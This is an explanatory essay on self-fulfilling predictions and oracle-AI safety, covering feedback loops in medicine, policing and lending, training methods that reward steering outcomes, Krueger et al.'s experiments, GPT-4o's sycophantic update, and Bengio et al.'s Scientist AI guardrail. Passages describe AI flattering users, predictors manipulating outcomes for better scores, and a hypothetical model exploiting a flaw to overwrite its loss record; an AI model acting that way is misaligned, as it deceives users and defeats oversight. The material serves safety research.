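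*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data from patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prognosis. Those patients do provide the missing information, but they may do better than others with the same prognosis would if treated, because doctors presumably tend to override predictions for patients who look stronger than their scores.

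None of these papers measured harm from a deployed model. The ECMO case is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and simulated patients who differed in a single yes-or-no feature. Their simulations produced harmful models with a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually strong. Doctors do, however, use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile.

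The most direct way to measure a medical model's influence is a cluster-randomised trial, which both groups of researchers recommend. Some doctors or hospitals, picked at random, get access to the model and the rest don't. The difference in outcomes between their patients is the model's influence compared with no prediction. Such trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the end.

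### Patrols and arrests

A police forecast can keep confirming itself even if it has no effect on crime, because it affects which crimes the police record. Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal populations and equal amounts of crime. The city divides its patrols in proportion to the arrests a model predicts in each district, and arrests rise in proportion to patrols. If A happened to have 70% of last year's arrests, it gets 70% of this year's patrols and again has 70% of the arrests. An offender in A is then 2.3 times as likely to be arrested as one in B. Here f(p) = p, so every split is self-consistent, and retraining preserves the initial imbalance.

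If the city instead sent every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, a 51–49 split would become 100–0 in one round.

Records that don't depend on patrols weaken the loop. Suppose a tenth of recorded crime comes from residents' phone calls, half of them from each district, and patrols supply the rest. Then A's share of the records is f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. The stable forecast is 50%, which is correct, but retraining approaches it slowly. If the first forecast is 70%, A still gets 62% of patrols after five yearly retrainings. If people in A report crime more readily and make 60% of the calls, the constant term rises to 0.06 and the forecast settles at 60%, even though the two districts still have equal crime.

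These numbers are invented. Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower arrests where patrols are heaviest and weaken the loop further. In the medical examples, the hospital's records count deaths correctly. The police model, however, can predict arrests perfectly and still be badly wrong about crime, and neither its training data nor an accuracy check on arrests would reveal this.

### How bad a self-confirming prediction can be

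Stuart Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that there is in principle no limit to how far a stable prediction can take the world from what would have happened without it. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to go up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount. Whatever the charity predicts, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead always adds £1 to the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

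The donor's response has a slope of 1, so the multiplier 1/(1 − s) is infinite, and the push of £1 carries the stable prediction all the way to the end of the range. If the charity met such a donor repeatedly and retrained its forecast each time, starting from £1,000,000, it would be wrong by only £1 in every round on the way down. (It would also need a million rounds.)

Armstrong could have written the original cheque for any amount, and the accurate prediction would still have been £0. The same is true of probabilities. If f(p) = t + 0.5(p − t) for any target t between 0 and 1, the only self-consistent forecast is t, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The probability without a forecast, b, can take any value because it isn't in the formula.

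This is also why accuracy checks can't reveal the problem, since they compare a forecast p with the frequency f(p) that follows it, while influence is the difference between f(p) and b. Two lenders could both forecast a 20% default rate and both see 20%, even though one has doubled its borrowers' defaults and the other has halved them. Finer checks such as multicalibration don't help, because they also use only outcomes that occurred with the forecasts in place. Accepting a looser match doesn't help either. Armstrong notes that if the charity's prediction only had to be within £1, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 would pass.

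Armstrong doubts that real donors behave like this. People usually decide how much to give for reasons that a forecast barely affects, and many real self-fulfilling predictions, such as those in politics, concern outcomes that could easily have gone either way. In the lender example's terms, the slope is usually well below 1 and announcing the expected outcome has little effect, so the stable forecast stays near b.

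Armstrong is more worried about predictions that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit asks a very capable AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may conclude that something is about to go badly wrong and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may look for anything that could earn that much, find one very risky project and put everything into it. Armstrong's most exotic example is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT if they are read as positions in the alphabet, which hints that the owner should build a superintelligence, and the superintelligence could then earn exactly that sum. The AI could choose this number without having superintelligence as a goal, as long as it recognized that the prediction would come true.

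A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a simple predictor's training data contains nothing like such an answer. Armstrong replied that a predictor could reach it gradually, by learning from small effects on people how to produce larger ones. That is possible, but retraining on its own moves the forecast only to an outcome that the previous forecast has already brought about. It could reach £192 billion only if an earlier forecast had led to a profit of about that size. A system that can predict how people will react, and works out directly which answers would come true, does not have this restriction. Armstrong's exotic examples are therefore a more serious objection to that kind of oracle than to a bank that refits its model every year.

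### When influence is the purpose

Plenty of influence is harmless or welcome. A search engine has to put something first, and whatever it puts there will get extra clicks. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students may not graduate and spend more on helping them. The districts want the predictions to change the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours, so that doctors can prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. When doctors succeed, the forecasts look inaccurate, as with the readmission model, and the hospital may stop using them.

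Accuracy after publication can be a poor standard for such cases, as a collision warning shows. Suppose that in a certain kind of near miss, 40% of drivers crash if there is no warning, and that drivers brake harder when the warning gives a higher probability of a crash, p. Let the resulting crash rate be f(p) = 0.4 − 0.38p (invented numbers again). If the warning says a crash is certain, only 2% of drivers crash. The forecast is then off by 98 percentage points, but it prevents 38 crashes per 100 drivers.

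Retraining the system on what happened after its warnings would make it prevent fewer crashes. The first refit would lower the forecast from 100% to 2%, and 39% of drivers would crash. Further refits would converge to an accurate forecast of 29%, with 29% of drivers crashing. This stable system would still prevent some crashes compared with no warning, but the inaccurate 100% forecast prevents more than three times as many.

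The alarm is less wrong when read as a prediction of what will happen if the driver doesn't brake. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach for medicine under the name "prediction under intervention", in which a model estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Doctors could then compare treatments directly, and a successful treatment wouldn't count against the forecast. The data are hard to get, because such models ideally need randomised trials. Without them, the models depend on strong assumptions about why past patients received the treatments they did.

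People disagree about whether designers should aim for beneficial influence. Khosrowi, as summarised by Fybish and Susnjak, contrasts an "appraisal" view, on which influence can be a good thing, with a "mitigation" view, on which modellers should anticipate people's reactions and counteract them. He finds both unsatisfactory. Under the appraisal view, a modeller's values may shape the predictions so much that nobody has reason to believe them. Drivers would soon learn to ignore a collision warning that always shows 100%, for example. The mitigation view may lose real benefits.

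Heitzig sees influence as the reason to consult an oracle, since people ask questions so that they can act on the answers.

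## Training choices that bring the incentive back

A predictor that learns only from recorded outcomes settles on stable predictions, if it settles at all, because its updates leave out the effect of its predictions on those outcomes. Developers can lose this property without noticing. Switching from one standard training method to another can turn the search for stable predictions into one for optimal predictions, even when the score and the prediction task stay the same.

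### Two updates from the same coin

The coin that lands heads with probability f(p) = 0.575 + 0.25p has a stable forecast of 76.7% and an optimal one of 90%. If the current forecast is 80%, the coin lands heads 77.5% of the time.

Ordinary training on recorded flips follows only the accuracy term. Here that term is 2 × (0.775 − 0.8) = −0.05, so the forecast falls towards 76.7%.

A policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, trains a system by having it try different answers and making the ones that score well more likely. Suppose the forecaster announces 75% before half the flips and 85% before the other half. After a forecast of 75%, heads comes up 76.25% of the time and the average score is −0.181. After a forecast of 85%, heads comes up 78.75% of the time and the average score is −0.171. The higher forecast is five times as far from the actual frequency of heads, but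 it scores better because it makes the coin easier to predict. The update therefore makes the higher forecast more likely, and the average forecast rises from 80% towards 90%.

Treutlein and Hudson trace the difference to the order of averaging and differentiation. Ordinary training averages the derivatives of the scores, while a policy gradient estimates the derivative of the average score, and that average depends on f.

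Q-learning, another standard method, also finds the optimum. It estimates the score that follows each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate. For the coin, the estimates would approach −0.190 for a forecast of 70%, −0.175 for 80%, −0.170 for 90% and −0.175 for 100%, so it would pick 90%.

Both methods produce steering only if each forecast is scored on flips made after it was issued. If they used old flips, they would train for ordinary accuracy. Even with new flips the signal is weak, because a single flip's score is a poor estimate of the average. Reliably distinguishing the average scores of 75% and 85% forecasts would take roughly 5,000 flips at each forecast.

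Developers often have good reason to use these methods. For example, when people grade an oracle's written answers, developers can't differentiate the grade, but they can still train the oracle by trial and error, which requires only the grade.

The no-regret guarantee similarly depends on how regret is defined. It leads to stable mixtures because it compares models on the data that actually arrived. Treutlein and Hudson point out that other researchers define regret by how each alternative model would have scored if it had been deployed instead. Under that definition, only algorithms that approach optimal predictions have no regret.

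### Estimating the steering term on purpose

Some researchers want to restore the steering term. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) argue in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* that work on stable points misses the main purpose of training, low loss in actual use.

Suppose a shop sells 10 − 2θ items a day at a price of θ. An analyst who treats yesterday's sales as fixed will conclude that a higher price would have earned more, as long as the shop sold something. If the shop keeps raising its price in small steps, it ends at a price of 5, where nobody buys anything. That price is stable because, with sales fixed at zero, no other price would earn more. The optimal price is 2.5, which sells five items and earns 12.5. Izzo and colleagues use an abstract version of this problem, in which the stable point is also twice the optimum.

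The performative gradient descent algorithm estimates how the data react by comparing past deployments. For the coin, it might first deploy forecasts of 50% and 70%. Heads would come up 70% and 75% of the time, so the estimated slope of f is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. At 70%, the accuracy term is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 and the steering term is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The algorithm adds them, moves the forecast up, and estimates the slope again from the latest deployments.

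With richer data, the developer must assume the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean, and then track how the mean moves. In the paper's simulations, adding the steering term cut a spam filter's loss by roughly 9% compared with ordinary gradient steps. In a regression problem where the stable and optimal models were far apart, it cut the loss to less than a tenth.

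The models in these simulations had very few parameters. The method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be applied directly to a large neural network. Trial and error on live scores doesn't have this restriction, and it brings back the steering term whether or not anyone intends it to.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), reports the founding experiment on unwanted steering. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that the learning system itself causes. They tested whether changing only the learning method, while keeping the same performance measure, could make a system start exploiting such shifts.

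They distinguish four things one can say about an incentive. It is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way. On the live coin, the incentive to announce 90% is present whatever the training method. It is hidden from a method that differentiates the scores of recorded flips and revealed to a policy gradient, which may still fail to pursue it for lack of flips. (A control incentive, which concerns the training score, is narrower than an incentive that is merely present.)

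In their prediction test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. Both numbers are drawn from normal distributions centred on zero, and the loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both is best at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all of the other number's variance at the next step. A learner fails the test if it accepts the extra error now to reduce its error later.

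Ordinary gradient descent almost never produces a network that manipulates later questions. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* offers an explanation. Suppose part of a network makes one answer slightly worse in order to make a later question easier. Training on the first question weakens that part, but training on the later question strengthens whatever produced the easy answer, which may be a different part. Other parts can therefore benefit from the manipulation without contributing to it, and the part that manipulates tends to disappear.

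Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a model's settings. It trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-performing 20% with the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the method chooses which copies to overwrite by their latest loss, which gives an advantage to a copy that has kept its second number at zero. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

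The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent half a point more in the current round and a full point less in the next. The intended behaviour is to defect, because the designers wanted an agent that cares only about the current round. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to get more later, just as a steering predictor accepts an error now to make the world easier to predict later.

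Agents trained with a policy gradient on the current reward alone learned to defect. Adding population-based training made them cooperate, especially with large populations and short intervals between selection steps. They cooperated even when selection happened after every round. An agent that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 per round, while cooperators earn zero, so selection soon replaces it with a copy of a cooperator.

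Q-learning also failed, even without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and to pick a random move 10% of the time, and 10 of 30 agents still ended up cooperating in most rounds. Such an agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly sees a reward of −1/2 when it defects and zero when it cooperates. The average rewards for the two moves stay close together, at around −0.07, and the agent never learns that defecting is better. In some runs, this continued for 50,000 rounds. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, though, and agents with an ordinary start always learned to defect.

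### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train at once in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at each step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection between learners no longer favours the one that made the change. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain training, except with only ten learners and selection at every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. It also kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time.

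The method did not work in the third experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click and puts one at the top of the page. Seeing an article there makes that type of user more interested in the topic. Users who like what they see come back more often, and the rest gradually leave.

The simulation is designed so that the site's audience and its interests shift under any training method. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and changed both the audience and its interests faster. Greater accuracy could by itself cause larger shifts, so learners need to be compared at equal accuracy. In that comparison, learners trained with population-based training had shifted their users more than the other learners when accuracy was above 60%, but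 less when it was below 60%, presumably because a weak predictor can't exploit an audience that is easier to predict.

Swapping did not noticeably change these shifts, and when there was no selection it mostly slowed learning. Each copy of the site soon had its own kind of audience, so a recommender that moved between copies kept meeting users unlike those it had just learned from. A real platform would have a further problem, because it has only one population of users to train on.

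### When people do the selecting

Development teams train several versions of a model, try them on real users and keep the one that does best. Population-based training automates this manual process.

Suppose three teams at the lender each retrain a model until its scores settle. The first team's records are accurate. Separate bugs make the second team's records understate the default rate by two percentage points and the third team's overstate it by the same amount. As before, a score of p leads to a default rate of f(p) = 0.08 + 0.6p.

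| Records | Settled score | Defaults | Loss on its own loans | Loss on the clean model's loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Understated | 15% | 17% | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Overstated | 25% | 23% | 0.178 | 0.163 |

A manager who compares the models, each on its own loans, will keep the one with the understating bug. None of the three training runs included a steering term, but the manager's choice introduces one. Here it happens to favour borrowers. If the response were f(p) = 0.32 + 0.6p, the clean model would settle at 80% and the model with the overstating bug would score best by the same margin. The last column leaves steering out by comparing all the models on the same loans.

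An automated search over thousands of settings can find much more steering than a choice among three models, which is limited to whatever steering those models happen to contain. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of searching for a learning algorithm by scoring each candidate on its total loss over a period of live use. Such a search would select algorithms that take their own effects into account, even if it started from ones that ignore them.

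An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product, much like the cluster-randomised trials of medical models, so the results include each version's effects on its own users. The test is therefore a good way to measure how a model affects people, but using it to choose a predictor is risky if the predictor shouldn't be selected for its influence on users.

### Retraining on what users picked

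Users can also do the selecting. An image generator such as Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up in public datasets that are used to train later models.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. In each round, the model produces K samples, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The user picks sample x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where the reward r(x) reflects how much users like x.

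Suppose two styles of picture start out equally common, and users pick style A over style B 60% of the time when they see one of each. If each request returns two samples and a share p of the pictures is in style A, then A's share of the picks is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6. Retraining on the picks raises A's share from 50% to 55%, then to 60% and 65%. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. A mild preference has nearly eliminated style B, although users would still pick it 40% of the time when shown both.

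Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens generally. The average of e^r rises in every round by an amount proportional to its variance, until all remaining samples have the highest reward found in the original model. When K is very large, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as maximising

average reward − (1/t) × distance from the original model,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Companies use this objective to train chatbots on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here the penalty for leaving the original model shrinks with every round.

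Each fit in this loop is ordinary imitation of fixed data, like the lender's retraining, and no developer wrote in a reward. But the data now record which outputs people picked, so any feature that gets an output picked will spread, whether it makes the picture better or only makes people more likely to click on it.

Mixing in real data limits the drift. If half of each round's data are real pictures split evenly between the styles, style A settles at 55%. If only a tenth are real, it settles at 79%. Real data offer less protection when somebody picks samples to mislead the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested honest and malicious picks on small images of animals and vehicles. Honest picks led the model to produce more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward in that experiment. Adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent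 the damage from malicious picks.

Tastes may also change as people get used to what the model produces. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences move towards the model's average output after every round. They cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. Without real data in this loop, any output with a large enough early lead, both in the model and in users' tastes, will come to dominate, and users will by then prefer it.

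With enough real data, the loop reaches the same end state from any start, but the proof requires a lot of it. Wei and colleagues bound how strongly a round of picks reacts to a change in the model. Their bound guarantees convergence only if picked outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data. If users would choose their favourite over their least favourite 88% of the time, the limit is about 0.7%. Like the condition ρ < 1, this limit covers the worst case, and the two-style example settles with far less real data.

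### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

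People at OpenAI then selected the model for release. Its results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went with the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode differs from the coin example because the reward was for approval, not accurate prediction. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the episode involved both routes by which live reactions can affect a model, a reward during training and a choice between models afterwards. An oracle rewarded for answers that users liked would have a control incentive over their opinions, however carefully its developers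 had designed its accuracy score.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But rewarding long-term satisfaction also rewards a chatbot for lasting changes in what its users find satisfying. A rating given right after an answer mostly can't reward such changes.

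### Accuracy as a learned goal

A predictor might also come to steer outcomes without being rewarded or selected for it. Demski raised this possibility in October 2019 in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Suppose a stock analyst plans to write that Acme's shares are overpriced, then realises that saying so would lower the price. She can look instead for a claim that would still be true after people had read it, but ordinary prediction doesn't need this extra step. A machine-learning system treats data about itself like any other data, and it can't use its own answer as an input before it has produced one.

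In the comments, Lukas Finnveden objected that this holds only for training on a fixed dataset. If developers publish each prediction, wait for the outcome and then compute the loss, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers. Developers might do this while believing they were still doing ordinary supervised learning. John_Maxwell answered that gradient descent doesn't simulate the future. Both points fit the coin example. Gradient descent on published forecasts reaches a self-fulfilling forecast of 76.7%, but only by adjusting towards the observed outcomes. It doesn't search for the forecast that would make the coin easiest to predict. Finnveden's other example, an algorithm that makes larger random changes the more wrong it is, would stay longer at forecasts where the live loss is low, which favours 90%.

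Another commenter, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, showed that a small asymmetry can lock a predictor into one outcome. Her predictor announces either A or B at random according to its current beliefs, much as a language model samples one continuation of a text. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. Each refit on the latest outcomes therefore moves 1% of A's probability to B. From an even split, A's probability falls to 25% after 69 refits and eventually to zero, although a predictor that always announced A would have been right 99% of the time.

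None of these predictors has a goal. Training could also produce a model that works out its answers by pursuing one, which would be more worrying. In *Partial Agency*, Demski noted that his explanation of why manipulation dies out would then fail, because it relied on different parts of the network competing for credit. If one goal-directed process produces all the answers, it both makes a later question easier and gets the credit for answering it, and no other part can take that credit.

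Wei Dai, commenting on that essay, described a model whose goal is to minimise its recorded loss. It would answer a wide range of questions very well, but once it understood the computer it ran on, it might find an answer that triggered a software flaw and let it overwrite the record. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought this unlikely, because training should favour goals that are simple to express in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would have required them to understand genetics. Dai replied that with enough varied training data, a simple substitute goal would score worse than the goal of minimising recorded loss, so further training might replace it. Neither had experimental evidence to settle the question.

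A predictor could steer outcomes without tampering with its own hardware. Suppose one model has learned to report its actual estimate, and another has learned to give whichever answer will earn the best accuracy score. On a file of old coin flips, the two give identical forecasts, because no forecast can change an old flip and honest forecasts score best. Gradient descent on that file therefore doesn't favor either model. If both had an accurate model of how the live coin responds to forecasts, the first would announce 76.7% for it and the second 90%.

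## Is the absence of a steering incentive enough for a safe oracle?

An honest model and one that picks its forecasts for their scores can fit old records equally well. The safety case for oracles that learn only from records is that training will very probably produce the honest kind, or at least nothing that does serious harm. Step by step, the argument is:

1. No training signal depends on the effects of deploying the predictor.
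2. So training never favours a predictor for steering the world.
3. Serious harm would take many outputs that work together, which is very unlikely unless something favours it.
4. This stays true however often developers retrain the predictor.
5. The influence that remains is tolerable.

The early steps hold up better than the later ones.

### Safer than the alternative

Treutlein and Hudson claim only that stable oracles are safer than oracles that maximise their score after deployment. A stable oracle reports what it believes, so people who act on its forecasts at least have its actual estimate of the odds. It also doesn't choose which self-consistent forecast comes true. For the newspaper's bank, retraining ends at 10% or 90% depending only on which side of 60% it starts. Treutlein and Hudson would rather leave the outcome to accident than have an oracle choose it to serve a goal that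 people don't share.

An oracle with no incentive to steer can still cause harm by accident. If the newspaper drew its first forecast uniformly at random, it would have a two-in-five chance of setting off a slide towards a 90% risk. Treutlein and Hudson therefore claim only that such an oracle could be safer if there is a single self-consistent answer and it is safe, or if most self-consistent answers are harmless.

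They also warn that an oracle may change outcomes while looking for an answer that comes true. The safest oracles would therefore predict only things they can't affect. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes a similar ideal, an oracle that doesn't think about influencing the world at all. Forecasts of comets meet this standard, but people have more use for forecasts of elections, epidemics and bank runs, which can affect what they predict.

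### The rule, and what it leaves open

Bengio and colleagues make the much bolder claim that developers can make a dangerous predictor very unlikely. The predictor in their proposed design, Scientist AI, takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what someone would believe if they started with broad, neutral beliefs (the prior) and updated them on a fixed dataset exactly as the rules of probability require. The dataset marks most text as a record of who said what. For example, the statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, so a model can learn from it without picking up Ptolemy's mistake. This labelling should also keep the model from imitating the writers' goals.

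The argument starts with a rule that developers can follow. The score, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not depend on the effects of deploying its answers, whether developers observe, predict or merely want those effects. Live rewards and A/B tests would break this rule.

The predictor may still answer questions about its own effects. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work in training. Developers ask what the probability of an event would be if the predictor announced some number q, adding that it may well announce something else. They repeat this for different values of q, so the predictor learns what each announcement would do without being rewarded for the effects of its own announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring these answers are accurate remains an open problem.

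*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, which is developing the design, compares a predictor that steers outcomes to a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's World Cup result. The footballer can be right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training the predictor without signals that depend on the consequences of its predictions is meant to remove its incentive to steer, but it would still have the opportunity.

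Training therefore never favours a predictor because it steers, but it could still produce one that would steer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, lists several models that would look identical on historical data. One has learned to maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever get, and would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions. One has learned to minimise its total error, and would do best if nobody ever asked it anything again. Another has learned to have its forecasts match the eventual outcome, so it would gain by making its earlier forecasts come true.

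They also argue that training may settle on the honest model because it is simpler. Both honest and score-seeking models have to work out the probability of the event, but the score-seeking model must then calculate which announcement would score best. On historical data, this extra calculation always returns the probability it started with.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, by contrast, gives reasons to expect a predictor to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. A commenter objected that developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by confining an agent and asking it for forecasts. The reply was that the model that best fits the observations is likely to be a consequentialist anyway, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

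These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. The argument from generality is about how a model works out its estimate, which may well involve planning, such as deciding what to calculate next. The argument from simplicity is about what the model then does with that estimate. A model could plan its calculations and still report the result honestly, but being able to plan also brings it closer to planning what it announces.

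### Futures that training must treat alike

Gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. Fornasiere and colleagues want a predictor to be neutral in this sense, and Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality as a symmetry.

Let σ be any rearrangement of the possible futures that leaves the past and every event's prior probability unchanged. One example is swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has flipped yet. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as the predictor Q answers the rearranged question. Q is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every σ. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′.

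The Bayesian posterior has this property. Given a condition x and the dataset D, it assigns the event y the probability

P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D),

where P₀ is the prior. Rearranging the future changes neither of these prior probabilities, and it leaves D alone because D belongs to the past. Real predictors make lopsided errors while they are learning, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry of the training process and not of every model it passes through.

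Rewarding a particular outcome breaks the symmetry between outcomes. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying one makes shares rise and deploying the other makes them fall. If the developers score the first higher because they want shares to rise, then swapping rises and falls turns each predictor into the other, but the one that makes shares rise still gets the higher score.

The paper's main example is a random walk. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each round. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and the true chance equals the announcement, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is self-consistent, so accuracy alone does not restrain the predictor's choice among them. It could announce 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.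 The marker would take about 20 rounds to reach +10 and would then stay close to it, and every forecast would be accurate.

Swapping left and right rules this out. If a consequence-invariant predictor announces 75% when the marker is at −3, it must announce 25% when the marker is at +3, and 50% at zero. The predictor that steers to +10 doesn't meet this condition, because it announces 75% at both −3 and +3. Consequence-invariant training could still produce it by accident, but if the starting model favours neither side, training is equally likely to produce the predictor that steers to −10.

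Bengio and colleagues note that the symmetry gives no protection against a target that is its own mirror image, such as zero. A predictor that announces 25% when the marker is to the right of zero and 75% when it is to the left is consequence-invariant, and it keeps the marker within one step of zero about 78% of the time. If the predictor always announced 50%, the marker would typically be about 100 steps from zero after 10,000 rounds.

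The protection also depends on how many equally probable alternatives a target has, and on whether the predictor's questions can express them. On a ring of positions with a random starting point, no position stands out, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer to any particular one. The paper doesn't analyse how many such alternatives real harms have. For example, a rise in share prices is roughly the mirror image of a fall, but it is harder to name a similar counterpart for a disabled off switch.

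Swapping outcomes also does not detect a reward for predictability, which is the usual source of steering. For the coin with f(p) = 0.5 + 0.75(p − 0.5), forecasts of 0% and 100% get the best live scores. The two score equally well, so rewarding the live score favors neither heads nor tails. The plain-language ban on consequence-dependent signals does exclude this reward, but Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the ban and the symmetry to future work.

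### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

The paper's safety bound covers a predictor behind a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a harm the designers have specified, with and without the answer's release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

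A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no predictions at all. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every point in training,

the probability of having a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose we group all the randomly initialised predictors by approximate loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

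To prove this, we group the trained predictors by loss in the same way. In each group, the dangerous fraction is at most C times what it was before training, and so at most C × R. The overall fraction is an average over the groups, so it is also at most C × R. We compare predictors with similar losses because a typical random network encodes too little information to steer anything, so its harmlessness would not be evidence that a trained network is harmless.

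Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require the guardrail to be wrong many times in the same direction. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 people over 100 critical turns of conversation each, so the guardrail would have to pass 10,000 messages it should have stopped. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

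The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the number can be very different. Suppose one predictor in a million in some group has the mistaken idea that lonely people are better off without their friends. That idea alone could make it pass all 10,000 messages, and R would then be at least one in a million. The paper answers that a misconception this broad would contradict much else the predictor has to get right, and so increase its loss.

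An appendix supports the answer with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension for each of the vast number of possible questions. If the vector's direction were random, the questions that matter for one harm would on average get a share of the squared error equal to their share of all questions. For 10,000 questions out of a billion, that is 0.001%. Large departures from this average are extremely rare in so many dimensions. But the argument weakens if errors on the dangerous questions add unusually little to the loss, so Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight.

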